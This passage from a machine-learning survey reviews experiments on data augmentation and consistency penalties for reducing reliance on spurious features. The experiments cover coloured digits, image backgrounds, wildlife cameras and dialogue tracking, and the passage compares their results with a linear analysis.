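| Huang and colleagues | The spurious feature contains the label | Yes | With augmented ERM, only for reversed copies or in the limit of infinite noise |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen | Spurious features differ between classes in training | Yes, in pairs | With an infinite penalty, if the pairs cover every spurious direction |
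| Yang and colleagues | Chance, in a limited sample | Yes | At once with the consistency constraint; generally only as data accumulate with augmented ERM |
| Gao and colleagues | Too few training domains | No | Yes, when only the spurious features are redrawn |
| *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* | A hidden cause, or an effect of the label on the inputs | No | Generally only in the limit of infinite noise; the core weights can stay biased |
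| Kaushik and colleagues | A hidden variable links the spurious feature to the label | Yes | Argued by analogy with interventions, without a theorem |
| Joshi and He | The label shifts both core and spurious features | Yes | Yes, but the weights on unedited core features do too |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | The label causes the spurious feature | No altered examples | No |
| *NeuronTune* | The spurious feature follows the label in one group and its opposite in another | No altered examples | Only if the groups are equally large |
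| Bombari and Mondelli | Correlation with the core features | No altered examples | On average, without a ridge penalty |
| Vlontzos and colleagues (theorem) | Unmeasured causes shared with the label | No altered examples | Not at any finite ridge strength |
| Khani and Liang | The spurious feature is a weighted sum of core features | Yes, with the feature deleted | By deletion, which can raise the test error |

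## What experiments on trained models show

A trained network may rely on the spurious feature more or less than the linear analysis predicts, because it learns its own features, can treat originals and copies differently, and usually stops training before the loss reaches a minimum. One can test whether the permanent bias survives by training the same network on the originals, on the copies, on both, and on both with a consistency penalty, then changing the spurious relation at test time. Huang and colleagues made several comparisons of this kind in 2021, and Gao and colleagues compared different edits in 2023. Both groups used models that are small by current standards. Two papers from 2025 add less direct evidence. Calculations without a named source are new.

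### Two regressions on measured data

In the experiment closest to the regression example, Huang and colleagues predicted the biological activity of chemical compounds from yes-or-no features. They added a spurious bit that was 1 in training for compounds with above-median activity and 0 for the rest, then reversed it at test time. Each augmented copy had a random bit, and the penalised model used the loss-level penalty with λ = 10. The table gives the root mean squared error on the test compounds. A model trained without the bit or label noise had an error of 1.23.

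| Label noise | ERM on the originals | Augmented ERM | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.97 | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 4.33 | 2.52 | 2.04 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 3.47 | 2.99 |

Without label noise, the augmented copies removed most of the harm and the penalty removed the rest. Measured as squared error, augmented ERM had about 14% of the excess error of plain ERM.

Linear least squares with unlimited data would also leave some excess error. Random bits in the copies halve the bit's covariance with the activity that the other features leave unexplained, but they don't reduce the bit's variance, so its weight falls to half or less but not to zero. The remaining excess error would be 42% if the other features did not predict the bit at all, and 14% if they explained about 45% of its variance. The measured result is therefore compatible with the linear mechanism.

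The gap between augmented ERM and the penalised model widened with label noise, as the linear formula predicts. But noise also more than doubled the penalised model's error, which means much of the increase in error is unrelated to the bit. The loss function also matters. With a loss that gives less influence to badly fitted examples, the errors at 40% noise were 1.33 for augmented ERM and 1.31 for the penalised model.

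Another regression uses data from a physical device with a known hidden cause. A laptop screen shows three-by-three-pixel images, a webcam records them, and a photodiode measures the light. A hidden variable controls two LEDs, one affecting the webcam and the other the photodiode. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* added random noise to the pixels and fitted polynomial models to 1,000 samples from each of 12 datasets. Estimates with the added noise were closer to the true effect of the pixels than those from ordinary regression, and estimates from IV-like regression were closer still.

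We can conclude little about spurious features in particular from this result. The noise had a tenth of the pixels' covariance. In a linear model, such noise divides every weight by 1.1, whether the weight reflects the screen or the LEDs. The improvement could come just from shrinking weights that were too large overall. Most of the fitted models were quadratic, so the shrinkage was probably uneven, but nothing directed it at the hidden cause.

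### Coloured digits

Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task is to tell digits below five from the rest. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses shape alone is right at most 75% of the time. In training, colour agrees with the label more often than shape does, but a model that used colour alone would be right only 10% of the time on the test set.

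Huang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 20,000 digits, with two kinds of copies. In one kind, the colour still mostly agreed with the label. In the other, they drew colours at random from the full range.

| Training | Accuracy with colour mostly kept | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the originals | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| augmented ERM | 40.9% | 29.6% |
| with the loss-level penalty | 72.6% | 73.1% |

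Augmented ERM performed worse than chance with both kinds of copies. Training with the penalty came close to the best achievable performance, and a penalty on predictions did about as well.

The linear analysis predicts this failure when the copies mostly keep the colour. The paper's main text and appendix give different colour rates, but in both the copy's colour agrees with its label more than 80% of the time, so a linear classifier trained on the pool would rely on the colour. The penalty worked even though only about 10% of the pairs differ in colour by one description, and about 26% by the other. Making copies of only a tenth of the digits gave similar accuracy.

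The network did slightly worse with randomly coloured copies than without any copies, even though random colours should make a model rely less on colour. This is probably because most random colours are easy to tell from pure red and pure green, so the network can use colour for red and green digits and not for others. The test digits are red and green, so the network treats them like originals. Telling copies from originals helped a flexible learner in the regression example, where the test cases resembled the copies, but here it prevents the copies from helping.

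The paper also measures how often a correct answer stays correct when the colour changes. With random-colour copies, this share rose from 63.5% to 88.2%, even though test accuracy fell. That would make sense if the network learned to ignore only unfamiliar colours, but the paper does not make clear which recoloured digits it used.

How strongly this experiment counts against the linear account depends on how often the training colours agree with the label, which is 80% in the appendix and 90% in the main text. Suppose a linear classifier has one input for shape and one for the difference between red and green. At 80%, adding random-colour copies would give shape slightly more weight than colour (0.44 against 0.40), and accuracy would be 75%, so the network's failure would be a clear departure from linear behaviour. At 90%, colour would keep the larger weight and the linear classifier would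 fail too.

Pairing each copy with its original helped but was not essential. Huang and colleagues also gave the originals and the colour-keeping copies, as two separate groups, to methods that look for a relation that holds equally well in both. These methods use the group each example belongs to, but not which copy matches which original. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation reached 66.9%, and a related method reached 68.7%.

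In 2025, *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* reported that augmentation alone substantially improved results on coloured digits. The augmentation slightly shifted hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. IV-like regression did about as well as the best competing methods, and the version that chose α by cross-validation did best.

These gains are consistent with the earlier failure because the altered digits replaced the originals, so the network had no unaltered group for which it could learn a separate rule. As in the linear analysis, a little noise should reduce the reliance on colour without removing it, because red and green are still easy to distinguish after small changes of hue.

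### Rotated digits, where copies are enough

Huang and colleagues trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by any angle. The network did poorly when trained without augmented copies. When they added copies rotated by any angle, augmented ERM did very well, and none of the consistency penalties improved on it.

This agrees with the linear analysis. The original digits are all upright and the copies are rotated by random angles, so the angle doesn't help predict the label in either group. The network only needs to see rotated digits during training, and the copies provide them.

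In Huang and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, augmented ERM did worse than guessing, even though they describe random colours as "the best augmenter one can think of". This counts against their suspicion that good augmented copies are enough in general. The important difference between colour and rotation seems to be that only colour predicts the label in the originals.

Penalties help when the copies cover too few angles. In one test, the original training digits were rotated by 90° or 270°, the copies were rotated by angles around 45° or 225°, and the test digits were upright. Accuracy was 16.9% with the originals alone, 72.0% with augmented ERM and 86.6% with the loss-level penalty. The improvement varied by digit. Accuracy on the digit 1 rose from almost zero to 83% with the copies and 96% with the penalty. Accuracy on 0, which looks much the same from any angle, was already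 86% without copies.

The linear analysis does not explain how a penalty helps with angles that neither the originals nor the copies contain. Perhaps encouraging agreement between two angles leads the network to learn features that also work at a third. The linear model cannot do this because its features are fixed in advance.

The same task illustrates the earlier point that a strong penalty needs longer training. In a similar test where the copies were rotated by at most 30°, training for 160 passes through the data instead of 40 raised accuracy from 47% to 69% with a penalty of λ = 100, and from 83% to 89% with λ ≈ 16.

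### Photographs with new backgrounds

ImageNet-9 is a set of photographs in nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues made edited versions of it in 2020 to measure how much models rely on the background. Huang and colleagues used copies that place each object on the background of a randomly chosen picture. They compared all four kinds of training with a ResNet-50, a standard image network.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs, on objects placed on another background from the same class, on objects placed on a background from a different class, and on backgrounds without the object. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

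| Training | Ordinary photographs | Same-class background | Wrong-class background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| originals | 69.4% | 59.6% | 34.3% | 31.1% |
| copies only | 49.4% | 51.9% | 50.5% | 13.8% |
| augmented ERM | 64.0% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 22.3% |
| with a prediction-level penalty | 70.8% | 68.8% | 64.1% | 20.8% |
| with the loss-level penalty | 72.9% | 69.2% | 62.0% | 24.0% |

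The drop in accuracy from same-class to wrong-class backgrounds measures how much the predictions depend on the background. It is 25 points for training on the originals, 11 for augmented ERM and 1 for copy-only training. The linear analysis gives the same order for copies with an independent spurious feature. With a penalty, the drop is 5 or 7 points.

Augmented ERM's accuracy on backgrounds of randomly chosen classes is hard to explain. It was 58.1%, almost the same as on same-class backgrounds, but about eight in nine random backgrounds belong to the wrong class, so the model's other results suggest about 49%. For each of the other four models, the reported accuracy is within about two points of the same estimate. If the 58.1% is right and the reported accuracy on wrong-class backgrounds is too low, augmented ERM relied on the background much less than the table suggests.

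Results on bare backgrounds also differ from what a linear model would do. The loss-level penalty reduced the effect of a wrong background, yet the model trained with it recognised bare backgrounds slightly better than augmented ERM did. A linear model responds to the background the same way whether or not an object is present. A network can ignore the background when an object is present and use it when there is none, and a penalty on pairs that all contain an object does not prevent this.

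The penalties also raised accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas in the linear example with unlimited data they raise the error on the original inputs. When training data are limited, the penalties may help because the reduction in sampling error that Yang and colleagues describe outweighs the loss of useful information from the background.

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) changed each picture as little as possible so that a trained classifier would assign it a chosen label. One term in their objective kept the result similar to real pictures of the chosen class, and another limited the number of changed pixels. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures alone, using the chosen labels. A picture that still mostly showed a waterbird could therefore be labeled "landbird".

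The labels were chosen at random so that neither the original bird nor its background would predict them. The new classifier therefore had to learn from the alterations. In a linear model, the weights would then depend on how the alterations differ between the two labels. Training this way would reduce reliance on spurious features only if the alterations change the bird more than the background.

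The main test used WaterBirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Training with altered pictures gave 76.1% accuracy in the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training, but slightly lower overall accuracy (86.5% against 87.6%). Alterations made without the plausibility term gave 57 to 63% in the worst combination. Those alterations may have added background cues, since the classifier that guided them used the background.

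Sadiku and colleagues thus reduced reliance on the background substantially, but the title overstates the result, since accuracy in the worst combination was still ten points below overall accuracy. On a second dataset, where big dogs are mostly outdoors and small dogs indoors, they do not claim that their method beats ordinary training in the worst combination. They did not train on original and altered pictures together, so their results do not test augmented ERM.

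### Keeping the useful part of the background

Gao and colleagues also tested on real data whether edits should preserve the useful information in a background. In their iWildCam task, a model trained on data from 243 cameras must identify animals at other cameras. The targeted edit pastes an animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that have recorded its species, so the habitat stays plausible. In the BirdCalls task, which uses recordings from nine microphones, the edit places a bird's call only into recordings from the same region and varies the recording level.

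The experiments also included versions of the edits that used every background or region. The scores below are macro F1, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms and weights every species equally.

| Task | No augmentation | Any background | Matching background |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls, new microphones | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

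Matching backgrounds worked best, as the linear theory predicts, but using any background beat no augmentation. Limited data may explain this, as in the paper's simulations with few examples and domains. Another possible explanation is that pasting onto any background removes less of the useful information in practice than in the model, where the edit redraws that information completely.

The largest gain was on Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital outside the training set. Stain colour varies between hospitals, and the training data came from only three. Varying the stain colour gave 90.5% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method.

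Generic augmentations had mixed effects. RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image changes, did well on iWildCam and Camelyon17. Some methods that blend or mask examples lowered performance, perhaps because they also distort core features. As in the linear simulations, augmentation probably helped because data was limited. On iWildCam, generic augmentation improved results on new cameras about as much as expected from the improvement on familiar cameras, while the targeted edit improved them more.

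The benefit was smaller when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained CLIP model that already performed well. Pretraining had solved most of the hospital problem, so varying the stain colour raised accuracy at the new hospital only from 96.0% to 97.1%. The targeted edit raised the iWildCam score from 43.5 to 45.5.

All these comparisons concern which features to alter. They don't show what happens when the original examples stay in the training set, or whether adding a consistency penalty would help.

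### Questions and conversations

Huang and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about photographs, using copies with one object removed. Removing an object irrelevant to the question should not have changed the model's answer, but it did for 8.6% of the pairs with ordinary training, 7.5% with augmented ERM and 6.3% with the loss-level penalty. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed between 64% and 65%. A stronger penalty, λ = 10, reduced the changes to 3.9% but lowered accuracy to 57.7%. As in the regression example, the penalty that gave the most consistent predictions did not give the best results on ordinary data.

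In other pairs, removing the object changed the right answer, as in the zebra-counting example. The share of correct answers that stayed correct after the edit was 58% with ordinary training, 56% with augmented ERM, 35% with a prediction-level penalty and 72% with the loss-level penalty. Overall accuracy varied much less, from 46% with ordinary training to 50% with the loss-level penalty.

The paper's language-model experiment uses a fine-tuned version of BART to track what a user wants during a conversation, such as a hotel booking for three nights. The model can memorise the place names in its training data. The augmented copies of that data scramble the letters of each name in both the conversation and the correct answer. The test replaces the British names in the original test conversations with American names that the model has not seen in training. A prediction counts as correct only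 if every recorded detail is right.

| Training | Original names | New names | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| originals | 54.8% | 48.4% | 6.4 |
| augmented ERM | 59.2% | 53.1% | 6.0 |
| with a prediction-level penalty | 51.2% | 40.5% | 10.7 |
| with the loss-level penalty | 60.0% | 56.1% | 3.9 |

The copies improved both scores by more than four points but barely changed the drop between them, so augmented ERM made the model better overall without making it much less dependent on familiar names. The loss-level penalty, which used the same pairs, reduced the drop by about a third.

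This pattern resembles the permanent bias, but the mechanism may be different. A name is part of the correct answer here, so the model has to copy it rather than ignore it. Memorising names is also a problem of limited data, so a much larger set of names might reduce the drop without any penalty.
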